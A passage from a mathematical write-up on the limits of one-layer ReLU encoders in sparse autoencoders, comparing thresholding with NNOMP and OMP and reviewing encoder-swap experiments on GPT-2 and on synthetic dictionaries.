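
This follows from the separation test and generalises the earlier condition for tied weights with a separate bias for each unit. Minimising P(w) + N(w) with a linear program gives the amplitude ratio that r must exceed for atom i, however one trains the encoder.

The condition also shows that training cannot remove the dependence on amplitude when k ≥ 2. To work for every positive r, the row must have P(w) = N(w) = 0, which means it has zero response to every other atom. This is possible only if a_i lies outside the span of the other atoms. In a typical overcomplete dictionary the other atoms still span the whole space, so every unit fails on some codes once r is low enough.

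### The 120-degree atoms again

Take k = 2 and let the coefficients range from 1 to 2. The activations a₁ + 2a₂ and a₁ + 2a₃ both contain atom 1, and their midpoint is

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0.

Unit 1 should be on at both a₁ + 2a₂ and a₁ + 2a₃. If it is, then it must also be on at their midpoint, a₁ + a₂ + a₃, whatever its weights and bias. When the three atoms sum to zero, this midpoint is y = 0, where no atom is active and unit 1 should be off.

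The same argument works whenever x_max ≥ 2x_min. If x_max < 2x_min, the encoder with tied weights and zero bias recovers every support. So no free weights do better than tied weights for these atoms, whereas NNOMP recovers every nonnegative code with at most two active atoms at any amplitude ratio.

The limit depends on whether the inputs include y = 0. If every input has at least one active atom, a positive bias extends the range, allowing x_max to approach 3x_min. At that value the hulls meet at −a₁/2, which is the midpoint between a₁ + 3a₂ and a₁ + 3a₃ and also between a₂ and a₃. If every input has exactly two active atoms, the limit rises to 4x_min.

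An encoder can do much better if some combinations of concepts never occur, though it may then fail when they do. Barin-Pacela and colleagues study this with a split in which concepts 1 and 2 appear together in training, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 appear together only in testing. They argue that the encoder fits the combinations in the training data and then fails on new ones.

With the 120-degree atoms, unit 1 can use the row (1, 0.58), which responds to atoms 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 0 and −1. It then returns x₁ exactly on every training code, at any amplitude ratio. Unit 3 can do the same for x₃ with a row that responds with −1, 0 and 1. Atoms 1 and 3 never appear together in training. When they do appear together, the two pre-activations are x₁ − x₃ and x₃ − x₁, so with zero bias the encoder misses the weaker atom, or both atoms if they are equally strong. Tied weights would find both whenever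 r > 1/2. NNOMP does not depend on which combinations appeared in training, and it recovers the new pair exactly.

### How many active atoms one layer can handle

The Welch bound turns the separation test into a limit for every dictionary of a given size. The sum P(w) + N(w) is at least the total of the k − 1 largest absolute responses in the row. By the lemma above, some row of WD has a total of at least (k−1)ω once its response to its own atom is 1. An encoder can therefore find every support only if

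(k−1)ω < r,

again provided (k−1)² ≤ m−1. This derivation applies to all weights, biases and dictionaries with the given m and d.

The table below gives the limits for 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions. Its two columns of guarantees assume a coherence equal to the Welch bound, which no dictionary of this size can reach.

| Amplitude ratio | Tied thresholding guaranteed up to | Every one-layer encoder fails on some code from | NNOMP guaranteed up to |
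|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 atoms | 30 atoms | 14 atoms |
| 1/2 | 7 atoms | 16 atoms | 14 atoms |
| 1/10 | 1 atom | 4 atoms | 14 atoms |

Training can therefore improve on tied weights by at most about a factor of two in a dictionary that meets the Welch bound. The gain can be much larger in a dictionary with removable overlaps, such as the one whose atoms share the direction u.

Even if all coefficients were equal, no one-layer encoder of that size could find the support of every code with 36 active atoms, the GPT-2 SAE's average. Such an encoder might fail on only a tiny fraction of these codes, but a worst-case bound doesn't measure how often failures occur.

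When m is much larger than d, the condition requires more than about ((k−1)/r)² dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* sharpens this quadratic growth for large dictionaries. It first considers a purely linear readout Wy that must estimate every coefficient to within ε, for all codes with at most k nonzero entries between −1 and 1. The paper proves that this needs

d = Ω_ε((k²/log k)·log(m/k)),

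where Ω_ε means at least this order, with a constant that depends on ε. A suitable dictionary with d of order k² log m is enough. Unrestricted decoding needs only order k log(m/k) dimensions for a suitable dictionary, using a method that finds the code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients.

The sufficient condition uses tied weights and a random dictionary with entries ±1/√d. With enough dimensions, all overlaps between distinct atoms are below ε/k, so k active atoms together produce less than ε of interference.

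The lower bound is harder because a single large entry of WD is not enough to break a readout. The proof needs one row with many large entries, and it finds one as follows:

- If 2k entries in a row exceed ε/k in absolute value, at least k of them have the same sign. When those k atoms are active together with coefficient 1, their interference exceeds ε.
- The rank bound for matrices close to the identity, cited earlier and due to Alon, applies to the part of WD that belongs to any subset of atoms, since that part also has rank at most d. If d is too small, every subset of m/(4k+1) atoms therefore contains a pair with a response larger than ε/k.
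- Now draw a graph with one point per atom and connect two points if either atom's row responds this strongly to the other atom. No subset of m/(4k+1) points is free of connections. Turán's theorem, which limits how few connections such a graph can have, then implies that there are enough of them for some row to contain 2k large entries.

Theorem 12 in the same paper extends the result to readouts with a threshold. It assumes binary codes with at most k ones, k < √m, and a threshold t_i for each unit. If w_iᵀDx > t_i holds exactly when x_i = 1, for every unit and every such code, then

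d = Ω((k²/log k)·log(m/k)).

A corollary extends this to a bias followed by any increasing activation function. It also covers ReLU, because a ReLU output is positive exactly when its input is. Binary codes have r = 1, the easiest amplitude ratio, so allowing unequal coefficients cannot weaken the lower bound. The theorem requires the correct support for every code in the class, but not accurate values.

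The written proof leaves two small gaps. First, it treats only positive interference. The negative case can be handled by looking for responses above 1/(k−1) in magnitude instead of 1/k. Activating atom i and k − 1 atoms with such negative responses then makes the total response of unit i negative. Its threshold cannot be negative, because no atom is active at y = 0, so the unit stays off. Second, the proof applies Alon's bound to subsets that are large enough only when k²(4k+1) < m. For larger k up to √m, log(m/k) is at most about twice log k, so the theorem claims only order k², which the Welch argument already gives.

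These details matter for the earlier estimate of about 20,000 dimensions for a million concepts with 100 active. The paper's theorem for linear readouts is uninformative in that case, because it would require ε > 2.2 and an encoder that always returned zero would have an error of at most 1. The Welch argument still applies and shows that finding every support takes at least about 9,700 dimensions, so a hidden size of 4,096 is also too small for a one-layer encoder by this measure.

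NNOMP's proven advantage is that the limit in its coherence guarantee, μ < 1/(2k−1), does not tighten as the coefficients become less equal. The difference between k² and k log(m/k) is not a proven advantage, because the Welch bound permits coherence this low only when d is larger than about (2k−1)², assuming m is much larger than d.

### Why earlier positive results do not conflict

Several earlier papers prove that ReLU autoencoders can find supports. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, consider nonnegative codes with k = m^p active atoms and a coherence of at most m^(−ξ), where p < ξ. The encoder's rows must lie close to the atoms, and the smallest coefficient must not be too far below the largest. With a bias based on the average coefficient x̄, each unit is right with probability at least

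1 − exp(−2k·x̄²/(x_max − x_min)²).

*Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, published as *On the Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Autoencoders* (2019), proves a similar result with noise. The encoder's rows lie within δ of the atoms, where δ is at most of order 1/log d. The coherence must be at most δ/k, and k at most of order 1/δ². With a suitable negative bias, ReLU then finds the correct support with high probability. The paper calls the limit on k rather restrictive and suggests that it may come from the method of proof.

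O'Neill and colleagues reconcile these results with their theorem by noting that the results assume weights near the true dictionary and a random distribution of codes, and require only approximate or highly probable success. Those differences are real, but the conditions on coherence explain more. Both results assume that kμ is small, which by the Welch bound requires d to be much larger than k² in an overcomplete dictionary, and the lower bounds for supports don't rule out success when d is that large. Neither result guarantees exact values, so neither contradicts the rank argument.

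The randomness of the code matters less than it seems to. Under the conditions of Rangamani and colleagues, kμ shrinks faster than the lowest allowed amplitude ratio as m grows. Tied thresholding with a suitable bias therefore finds every support in a large enough dictionary, even if an adversary chooses the code. Their theorem is probabilistic because it bases the bias, 2x̄k(δ+μ), on the average coefficient x̄, while interference can reach x_max·k(δ+μ). If coefficients are spread evenly between x_min and x_max, 2x̄ exceeds x_max and no false detection can occur. *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* also proves a bound on interference that holds for every code, although the noise is random.

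The experiments in both papers are much smaller in scale than an SAE. Rangamani and colleagues used up to 4,096 random atoms in 100 dimensions, but with p at most 0.1, which means about two active atoms. They also lowered the bias from 2x̄k(δ+μ) to 0.3x̄k(δ+μ) so that the encoder would recover a large fraction of the support. The other paper used ten atoms in 784 dimensions, so its dictionary was not overcomplete, and only one atom was active at a time.

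The second paper also proves that gradient descent moves tied weights towards the true atoms if they start close enough and the number of samples is unlimited. For ReLU, no constant bias works for the whole proof, because a bias negative enough to give the correct support distorts the active values and interferes with learning. The paper proposes shrinking the bias as the weights improve. In the experiments, reconstruction loss also fell when training started from random weights or principal components, but the weights did not converge to the true atoms.

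## How the decoders do on typical codes

### Why worst-case limits stop near √d

When m is much larger than d, the Welch bound implies that the coherence μ is at least about 1/√d. The guarantee k < ½(1 + 1/μ) therefore covers at most about √d/2 active atoms for any dictionary. Signal-processing researchers call this limit the square-root bottleneck.

In the worst case, all the interference at a unit has the same sign. If k active atoms with coefficients of 1 each overlap the unit's atom by 1/√d, their contributions add up to k/√d, which reaches 1 when k = √d. If the signs of the overlaps vary like coin tosses, the contributions mostly cancel and the sum is typically about √(k/d), which reaches 1 only when k = d. Across m units, the largest sum is greater than this typical size by a factor of about √(2 ln m). The limit on k is therefore of order d/log m instead of √d.

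Better proofs cannot remove the bottleneck for every code. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (Mixon, 2012) constructs dictionaries with the lowest possible coherence that contain a linearly dependent set of little more than √(2d) atoms. Some codes of about that size are therefore ambiguous for any decoder, but they may be very rare.

"Rare" can be made precise by assuming a random support, with every set of k atoms equally likely. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, describe this as giving up a guarantee for all sparse codes to get one for most of them. The theorem they present, for the decoder that minimises the sum of absolute coefficients, also needs the coefficients to have random signs. Nonnegative codes don't, so they need a different result.

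### Average coherence and the random-support guarantee

Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2010), in *Why Gabor Frames?*, prove such a result for one-step thresholding. Only the positions of the active atoms are random, and the coefficients can have any values, including all positive ones. Besides μ, the result uses the average coherence

ν = (1/(m−1)) · max over i of |Σ_{j≠i} a_iᵀa_j|.

This is the largest average overlap between one atom and all the others, with positive and negative overlaps cancelling. It can be computed quickly without the Gram matrix by summing all the atoms, taking the inner product of the sum with each atom, and subtracting 1.

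A dictionary has the coherence property if

μ ≤ 0.1/√(2 ln m) and ν ≤ μ/√d.

The result also depends on the minimum-to-average ratio, MAR, which is the smallest squared coefficient divided by the mean squared coefficient of the active atoms. It equals 1 when all active coefficients are equal. For a dictionary with the coherence property, at least 128 atoms and no noise, thresholding finds the exact support with probability at least 1 − 6/m if

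k ≤ d/(2 ln m) and MAR > 800 k μ² ln m.

If μ is close to 1/√d and the MAR stays above a fixed value, k can be of order d/log m. With noise, the MAR must also exceed a constant times k ln m/(d·SNR), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio.

The proof reveals the active atoms one at a time and tracks the expected interference at a given unit. Before any atom is revealed, this expectation is at most ν times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Revealing an atom changes it by at most roughly μ times that atom's coefficient. A standard inequality for sums of bounded steps then shows that the interference at every unit is below 10μ‖x‖₂√(2 ln m) with high probability. The threshold must exceed this bound, so it depends on the norm of the code.

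If some coefficients are too small for the MAR condition, the same threshold still selects no false atoms, with the same probability. It also finds every atom whose coefficient is more than twice the threshold.

The constants make the theorem unusable for a dictionary the size of the GPT-2 SAE. With 16,896 atoms, the coherence property requires μ ≤ 0.0227, but by the Welch bound, μ is at least 0.035 in 768 dimensions. For the theorem to cover 36 equal coefficients, the dictionary would need at least about 15,900 dimensions, almost as many as it has atoms. Bajwa and colleagues note that the constant 10 in the threshold is conservative, and a direct calculation for random directions gives much better figures.

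Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon (2011), in *Two are better than one*, add a refit and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They require a lower coherence, μ ≤ 1/(164 ln m), and the limit on k now depends on the largest singular value of D. That limit is again of order d/log m when the singular values are nearly equal. With probability above 1 − 10/m, the error after refitting is at most about 5.1σ√(k ln m), plus 2.5 times the norm of the coefficients too small to detect reliably.

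They also give an algorithm that lowers ν by reversing the signs of some atoms, but this is not an option for nonnegative codes.

### A bias for the average interference

When the coefficients are positive, the interference has a nonzero mean. Giving each unit its own bias can largely remove that mean. The derivation below adapts the analysis of Bajwa and colleagues to this case.

Let ḡ_i be the average overlap between atom i and the other atoms, so that |ḡ_i| ≤ ν. If atom i is inactive and the support is random, each active atom is equally likely to be any of the others. The mean interference at unit i is therefore

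ḡ_i · Σ_j x_j.

This sum is always positive for nonnegative codes, so the mean interference at a given unit has the same sign for every code. If the coefficients had random signs, the sum would be zero on average.

Let X be the typical sum of the coefficients. Giving unit i the bias

b_i = −β − ḡ_i X

cancels the mean interference for a typical code and leaves a common threshold β for the fluctuations. When the sum of the coefficients differs from X, the remaining mean is at most ν times the difference. (For an active unit the sum leaves out x_i, which changes the mean by at most νx_i.) Average coherence then matters only to the extent that the sum of the coefficients varies between codes.

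If all atoms have the same average coefficient, the term −ḡ_i X is the bias that Arpit and colleagues proposed, and the extra threshold β turns off the inactive units that this bias leaves on.

This correction hardly matters for random directions. With 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions, ν is about 0.001, so 36 active atoms with coefficients of 1 produce a mean interference of at most about 0.04. The correction matters much more when atoms share a common direction. In the earlier example with overlaps of about 0.9, 36 active atoms raise every inactive unit to about 32.4 and every active unit to about 32.5. A bias could separate active from inactive units only if the sum of the coefficients were almost constant, since a single extra active atom raises the other units by 0.9. A free row orthogonal to the shared direction removes the problem whatever the sum is.

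### 36 active atoms in random directions

Suppose 16,896 atoms point in independent random directions in 768 dimensions, 36 of them are active with coefficients of 1, and there is no noise. The inner product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/d. Interference at an inactive unit is a sum of 36 such terms, so its standard deviation is √(36/768) ≈ 0.217. At an active unit the sum has 35 terms, so the standard deviation is about 0.213.

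Treating the interference as Gaussian gives the average number of errors at each threshold:

| Threshold | False positives | Missed atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 545 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 176 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 47 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 2.9 |

For example, a threshold of 0.5 is 2.31 standard deviations above zero. About 1.05 per cent of Gaussian values exceed that, which amounts to about 176 of the 16,860 inactive units. The counts vary between codes because the length of y varies, typically by 2 or 3 per cent.

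No threshold brings the average total number of errors below about eight. Keeping the 36 largest pre-activations is equivalent to a threshold of about 0.75 and gets about 32 of the 36 atoms right. It almost never recovers the exact support.

A better dictionary or encoder would not help much. By the Welch argument, the root-mean-square interference from 36 active atoms, averaged over all units, is at least about 0.21 for any dictionary of this size, compared with 0.217 for random directions. The same lower bound holds if the encoder weights are chosen freely, provided each unit responds to its own atom with 1. At a threshold of 0.5, weights that reach this bound would reduce the false positives from 176 to about 150.

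Refitting helps far more. A threshold of 0.5 selects about 212 atoms. These are linearly independent, so without noise a refit recovers the code exactly if they include all 36 correct atoms. This threshold misses 0.3 correct atoms on average and includes all 36 for about 70 per cent of codes. Lowering it to 0.4 raises that share to about 90 per cent. However, the extra atoms make the refit more sensitive to noise. With ordinary least squares, random noise causes nearly three times as large an error on 212 atoms as on the correct 36.

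For thresholding to separate active from inactive units without a refit, k must be smaller. The largest of n independent Gaussian values is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. With coefficients of 1, the largest interference at an inactive unit is thus about √(k/d)·√(2 ln(m−k)), and the largest loss at an active unit is about √(k/d)·√(2 ln k). The two must add up to less than 1, which gives

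k(√(2 ln(m−k)) + √(2 ln k))² < d.

Here the left-hand side is about 733 for k = 16 and 784 for k = 17, so the limit is 16, though it is not a sharp cutoff. With 16 active atoms and a threshold of 0.64, the Gaussian estimate gives about 0.16 errors per code, so roughly 85 per cent of supports are exactly right.

Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, use the same two kinds of error to prove that thresholding succeeds on large Gaussian dictionaries without noise if

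d > (8/MAR)·k ln(m−k).

The factor 8 comes from treating ln k as if it were as large as ln(m−k), and it lowers the limit here to nine active atoms. Codes that meet this stricter condition are decoded more reliably. In their simulations with 100 atoms, the condition matched the point where the success rate fell below about 99.5 per cent.

### OMP and NNOMP on the same codes

For orthogonal matching pursuit, Fletcher and Rangan (2011), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, prove that slightly more than

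d = 2k ln(m−k)

dimensions are enough to find the support with probability approaching one. This assumes a Gaussian dictionary, a growing k and a signal-to-noise ratio that tends to infinity. For 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions it gives k = 39, compared with 16 for thresholding. An earlier theorem by Tropp and Gilbert needed 4k ln m dimensions, which would allow only 19. That proof treated possible errors at different steps as if they were independent. Fletcher and Rangan instead use the fact that an inactive atom's correlations with successive residuals are closely related, so there are fewer chances of a large one.

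OMP selects by absolute value, but a short argument suggests the same limit for NNOMP. Suppose there is no noise and NNOMP has selected only active atoms so far. The residual ρ is orthogonal to every atom with positive weight. Let R be the set of the other active atoms. Taking the inner product of y with ρ gives

‖ρ‖² = Σ_{j∈R} x_j a_jᵀρ.

All the x_j are positive, so at least one atom in R must satisfy

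a_jᵀρ ≥ ‖ρ‖² / Σ_{j∈R} x_j.

When k is much smaller than d, a few random atoms are nearly orthogonal, so ‖ρ‖² is close to the sum of the squared coefficients in R, and the right-hand side is at least about ‖ρ‖/√k. Since ρ depends only on active atoms, its inner product with an inactive atom is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation ‖ρ‖/√d, and the largest such inner product is about ‖ρ‖√(2 ln(m−k)/d). An active atom therefore has the largest inner product with ρ if d > 2k ln(m−k).

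With 36 active atoms, the largest active pre-activation is typically about 1.45 and the largest inactive one about 0.85, so matching pursuit's first selection is typically correct by a wide margin. Thresholding fails because the smallest active pre-activation is only about 0.55, which is below the largest inactive one.

The limit of 39 is asymptotic, so it does not guarantee success on every code with 36 active atoms. In simulations with 100 atoms, Fletcher and Rangan found that OMP failed on 3 to 5 per cent of noiseless codes at the theoretical limit, for most values of k. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, it failed on 15 to 20 per cent.

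Thresholding and OMP therefore both handle on the order of d/log m active atoms, as long as the MAR does not become small. At equal amplitudes, their proven requirements on d differ by a factor of four. Fletcher and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute coefficients and has the same limit as OMP when noise is low. They argue that the lasso's main advantage over thresholding is that it can detect coefficients far below the average. Some methods do better than both thresholding and OMP. Without noise, minimising the sum of absolute coefficients subject to an exact fit needs only about 2k ln(m/d) dimensions when k is small, which would allow roughly 124 active atoms here.

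### Unequal coefficients on random supports

Thresholding's accuracy still depends on the coefficients' amplitudes when supports are random. The standard deviation of the interference is ‖x‖₂/√d, so one strong atom can hide many weak ones. If one of the 36 coefficients is 10 instead of 1, the standard deviation at inactive units rises from 0.217 to 0.42. At a threshold of 0.7, false positives increase from 10 to about 800 and missed atoms from 3 to about 8.

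More generally, d in the separation condition becomes d·MAR. If half the coefficients are 1 and half are 0.5, the MAR is 0.4 and the limit falls from 16 active atoms to about seven. The MAR is less strict than r because it compares the weakest coefficient with the average rather than with the strongest.

For NNOMP, unequal coefficients tend to help. In the argument above, the lower bound on the best active atom is proportional to the norm of the remaining coefficients divided by their sum. This ratio is smallest when they are all equal. Fletcher and Rangan saw the effect for OMP with 20 active atoms out of 100. With equal coefficients, it needed about 136 dimensions for a 3 per cent error rate. When the squared coefficients varied by up to a factor of 10 it needed about 105, and when they varied by up to a factor of 100, about 75. (They give 136 as the theoretical requirement too, but their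 formula gives 175 for these values.)

### Features that occur together

Under the random-support assumption, every combination of atoms is equally likely. Bandeira and colleagues caution that this is hard to justify for real signals such as images, whose large wavelet coefficients cluster along edges. In language, related concepts tend to appear in the same text.

The effect is visible in the variance of the interference at unit i, which for any distribution of codes is

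Σ_{j≠i} Σ_{l≠i} (a_iᵀa_j)(a_iᵀa_l) Cov(x_j, x_l).

With random supports and coefficients of similar size, the joint terms (those with j ≠ l) are close to zero and only the squared overlaps remain. If atoms j and l tend to be active together and both overlap atom i positively, their joint term is positive. A large group of such atoms can contribute far more through joint terms than through squared overlaps.

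Networks may learn this arrangement. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained ReLU autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings had similar directions. This clustering was weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. Interference between similar directions helps reconstruction because a passage containing "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", and the overlap between their directions raises the output for both.

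The same overlap can make a decoder detect "Christmas" in a passage where it is absent. Prieto and colleagues found that a ReLU still helps suppress such false positives. Researchers have paid little attention to such patterns. According to *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), earlier work mostly treated the side effects of superposition as random.

A small group of atoms is enough to defeat thresholding. Suppose ten atoms overlap one another by 0.2 and are orthogonal to the rest of the active atoms. Six of the ten are active, and all active coefficients are 1. The pre-activations are then:

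- 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 for each active atom in the group
- 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 for each inactive atom in the group
- 1 for an active atom outside the group, if it is orthogonal to the other active atoms too

No common threshold can keep 1 and reject 1.2. Separate biases for the units also fail, because a unit in the group would have to stay off at 1.2 but switch on at 1 when its atom is the only active one in the group.

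Average coherence barely reflects this, because the nine overlaps of 0.2 add only about 0.0001 to an atom's average overlap in a dictionary of 16,896 atoms. If supports were random, a code with 36 active atoms would contain at least one member of the group about 2 per cent of the time.

Free weights can solve the problem for this group. A row that responds to its own atom with 1 and to the other nine with 0 is only about 8 per cent longer than the atom, so it increases interference from random directions elsewhere by about the same percentage. NNOMP also works, although six active atoms with a coherence of 0.2 are outside its worst-case guarantee. At every step, the residual's inner product with each unselected active atom in the group is 0.8 higher than its inner product with any inactive member.

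One can check whether the random-support figures apply to a given dictionary by decoding a sample of activations with NNOMP and computing the interference that the resulting codes produce at inactive units. The same calculation is then repeated after randomly reassigning each code's coefficients to other atoms. If large interference values are much more common with the original codes, atoms that occur together are adding to one another's interference, and the Gaussian estimates will predict too few false positives. NNOMP's mistakes affect the comparison, so it helps to repeat it with the less certain atoms removed from the codes.

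## Testing an encoder on synthetic data and on trained sparse autoencoders

The worst-case limits and random-support estimates do not show how well a particular trained encoder does. One way to test this is to keep the dictionary fixed, compute codes with a slower decoder such as NNOMP, and compare them with the encoder's codes.

### Swapping the encoder

The test needs a trained SAE and a few thousand held-out activations.

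1. Run the encoder as usual. Then scale the atoms to length 1 and multiply each output by its atom's original length, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged.
2. Record the support, the values and the reconstruction error for each activation.
3. Subtract the decoder's bias from the activation and refit the values on the encoder's support by nonnegative least squares.
4. Run NNOMP on the same vector and stop it when it uses as many atoms as the encoder did.

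NNOMP refits its values, so step 3 refits the encoder's values too. Without this step, the benefit of refitting could be mistaken for a better choice of atoms. The fall in error from step 2 to step 3 comes from correcting the encoder's values, and any further fall in step 4 comes from choosing different atoms. NNOMP and the encoder have to use the same number of atoms because a refitted code with more atoms nearly always has a lower error.

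Besides the reconstruction error, three measures are useful, but they require the true codes and therefore synthetic data:

- Precision is the share of the selected atoms that are truly active.
- Recall is the share of the truly active atoms that the decoder selected.
- Value error is the distance between x̂ and x, usually divided by the length of x.

Precision and recall are informative only together. In the earlier example with random directions, thresholding at 0.5 selected nearly all of the 36 active atoms but also about 176 inactive ones, so recall was close to 1 and precision was only about 0.17. On real activations, we can still measure how often the encoder and NNOMP select the same atoms, but where they disagree, either could be wrong.

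We can create true codes for a real dictionary by taking NNOMP's codes x for a sample of activations as the truth and building new activations y = Dx + e, with e drawn from the residuals of other activations. The dictionary is then correct by construction, so every mistake comes from the decoder, and the codes keep realistic amplitudes and combinations of atoms. This version favours NNOMP, which chose the codes, so the test is worth repeating with the encoder's refitted codes as the truth.

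Published experiments often report only one score, the mean correlation coefficient. Researchers compute the Pearson correlation between each true coefficient and each learned one across many inputs, match true and learned atoms one to one to maximize the total correlation, and average over the matched pairs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that this score does not depend on the scale of the coefficients, so an encoder that returned half of every true coefficient would score 1. A low score could also come from either the dictionary or the encoder. They therefore also report precision, recall and the cosine similarity between learned and true atoms.

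### The gain when the dictionary is right

In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried replacing the encoder of a trained SAE at inference time. O'Neill and colleagues describe gradient pursuit, a relative of OMP that replaces the full refit with a gradient step, as a suitable solver for this. They tested the idea on synthetic data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions and three atoms active at a time.

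The Welch bound for a problem of this size is about 0.26, so the limit derived earlier implies that every one-layer encoder fails on some nonnegative three-atom codes if the smallest coefficient can be half the largest. NNOMP's guarantee covers at most two active atoms.

In the cleanest experiment, O'Neill and colleagues skipped dictionary learning and trained encoders directly on the true codes, using the cosine between the output and the true code as the objective. They compared a one-layer encoder with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have at least one hidden layer. The widest MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, reached a mean correlation about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. Since both were trained on the true codes, the difference reflects what one layer can compute and how well training achieves it.

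They repeated this comparison with 1,000 atoms in 200 dimensions, 20 active atoms and 500,000 samples, and the gap was slightly larger. By the Welch argument, no one-layer encoder can find every support at this size, even when all active coefficients are equal, because 19 times the bound of 0.063 is 1.2, which is more than 1.

Another experiment used the true dictionary and trained the encoders on reconstruction error alone. MLPs again scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the one-layer encoder. Optimising each code separately, starting from the encoder's output, scored highest but was much slower. By the paper's count, each iteration takes about as many operations as a full pass through the SAE.

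These synthetic encoders had no bias, even though the bias matters a lot for thresholding. O'Neill and colleagues found that adding one had no significant effect on the SAE, possibly because correlation barely penalises the small false activations that a negative bias would remove.

### True codes that a ReLU cannot return

O'Neill and colleagues drew the active coefficients from a standard normal distribution, so about half of them were negative. A ReLU encoder cannot return a negative number, which limits its score even without interference.

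Suppose a unit returned every positive coefficient exactly and zero otherwise. If its atom is active with probability p, the correlation between the unit's output and the true coefficient is

1/√(2 − 2p/π).

For three active atoms out of 16 this is about 0.73, and for 20 out of 1,000 it is about 0.71. The peak score with the true dictionary was around 0.75, close to the most one could expect from a sparse nonnegative code, so the score does not mean that bad inference lost a quarter of the code.

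The comparison between the one-layer encoder and the MLPs is still fair because the MLPs end in the same kind of nonlinearity. The comparison with the per-input solver is less clearly fair. As written in the paper, the solver's objective has no sign constraint, but an appendix mentions exponentiated codes, which are always positive. If the solver could return negative values, part of its advantage came from being able to do so.

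Negative coefficients also make the problem harder for every nonnegative decoder. An atom with a negative coefficient contributes to the activation in the direction −a_j, so the data effectively contain 16 opposite pairs of directions, and the encoder can represent only 16 of the 32 directions. The gain of 0.1 is therefore good evidence that a hidden layer can help, but weak evidence of how much it would help on nonnegative codes.

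### Three encoders on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues trained three models with the same number of atoms on 406 million tokens of text. The first was the GPT-2 SAE from the earlier sections. The second had an MLP encoder with 8,448 hidden units. The third computed its codes with 100 steps of the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), an iterative solver in which active units suppress others with overlapping atoms.

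To score interpretability, they asked GPT-4o to explain 500 random units from each model, then asked a second copy to predict from the explanation which examples would activate the unit. The F1 score combines the precision and recall of those predictions.

| Encoder | Active atoms per input | Normalised squared error | Dead atoms | Median F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer ReLU | 35.66 | 0.061 | 11% | about 0.6 |
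| MLP | 31.13 | 0.055 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 18.56 | 0.070 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP reconstructed better than the one-layer encoder and used fewer active atoms. The LCA had a higher error but used about half as many atoms. That count ignores values below 0.00001, because none of the LCA's codes was exactly zero. Because the sparsity differs, the LCA's error does not show whether it is a better or worse decoder. The paper attributes the LCA's weak interpretability score to poor tuning.

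More importantly, each model learned its own dictionary, so the MLP's gain could come from better codes, better atoms or both. We could only determine which by swapping encoders on one of these dictionaries. The F1 score doesn't settle this either, because it measures how well someone can predict a unit's activations from a description, and a unit can be easy to describe while missing many inputs that contain its concept.

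### When the SAE's own atoms are wrong

Barin-Pacela and colleagues carried out the swap in their March 2026 study. Their synthetic codes suit a ReLU because every active coefficient is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They used FISTA as the per-input solver. FISTA is an accelerated form of iterative soft thresholding that minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of absolute coefficients.

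With the true dictionary, FISTA reached a mean correlation of at least 0.95 at every size up to 10,000 atoms. SAEs levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, regardless of the number of dimensions. More training data did not help either. With 100 atoms in 47 dimensions and 10 active at a time, the ReLU and TopK versions stayed at about 0.35 to 0.45 as the number of samples rose from 100 to 100,000, while JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

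An appendix to the paper attributes this plateau to the encoder. But the comparison changed both the encoder and the dictionary, since FISTA had the true dictionary and the SAEs had to learn theirs. To separate the two effects, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze each SAE's learned dictionary and replaced only the encoder with FISTA. The scores stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, whether FISTA started from zero or from the encoder's output. A classical method that alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates reached 0.75 to 0.95 on small problems. They conclude that the learned dictionary is the main limit.

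The swap did not hold sparsity equal, because a fixed λ does not fix the number of active atoms, but the experiments covered a wide range of λ. For ReLU and JumpReLU with 5,000 atoms, the best setting raised the score from about 0.25 to about 0.4. The paper calls such gains modest, and they are small compared with the gap to 0.95. But this gain of about 0.15 is larger than the gain from an MLP in the experiments with known codes, so it would be too strong to say that the encoder did no harm. In further runs at different dictionary sizes, FISTA on the frozen dictionary again improved on the encoder, most clearly for combinations of atoms absent from training.

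The encoders also recovered the supports poorly. With 5,000 atoms and 10 truly active, the ReLU encoder activated about 120 atoms with a precision of 0.009, or roughly one correct atom per input. JumpReLU activated about 300 with a precision of 0.005. TopK activated about the right number, but its precision was 0.03. Choosing atoms at random would give a precision of 0.002.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues use precision and recall to judge the encoder separately from the dictionary, but these measures cannot do that when the learned atoms are so far from the true ones. At 5,000 atoms, the typical cosine between a learned atom and the true atom matched to it was only 0.2 to 0.35, so even a perfect decoder would have no correct support to find. Refitting on the encoder's support made the scores worse.

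TopK was different on small problems. With 100 atoms, its learned atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and the SAE scored about 0.87 on new combinations without FISTA. At this size, every one-layer encoder fails on some codes with ten active atoms unless the smallest coefficient is at least about 0.96 times the largest. The score of 0.87 shows that an encoder can do well on average despite this worst-case limit, though the SAE's precision was only 0.49.

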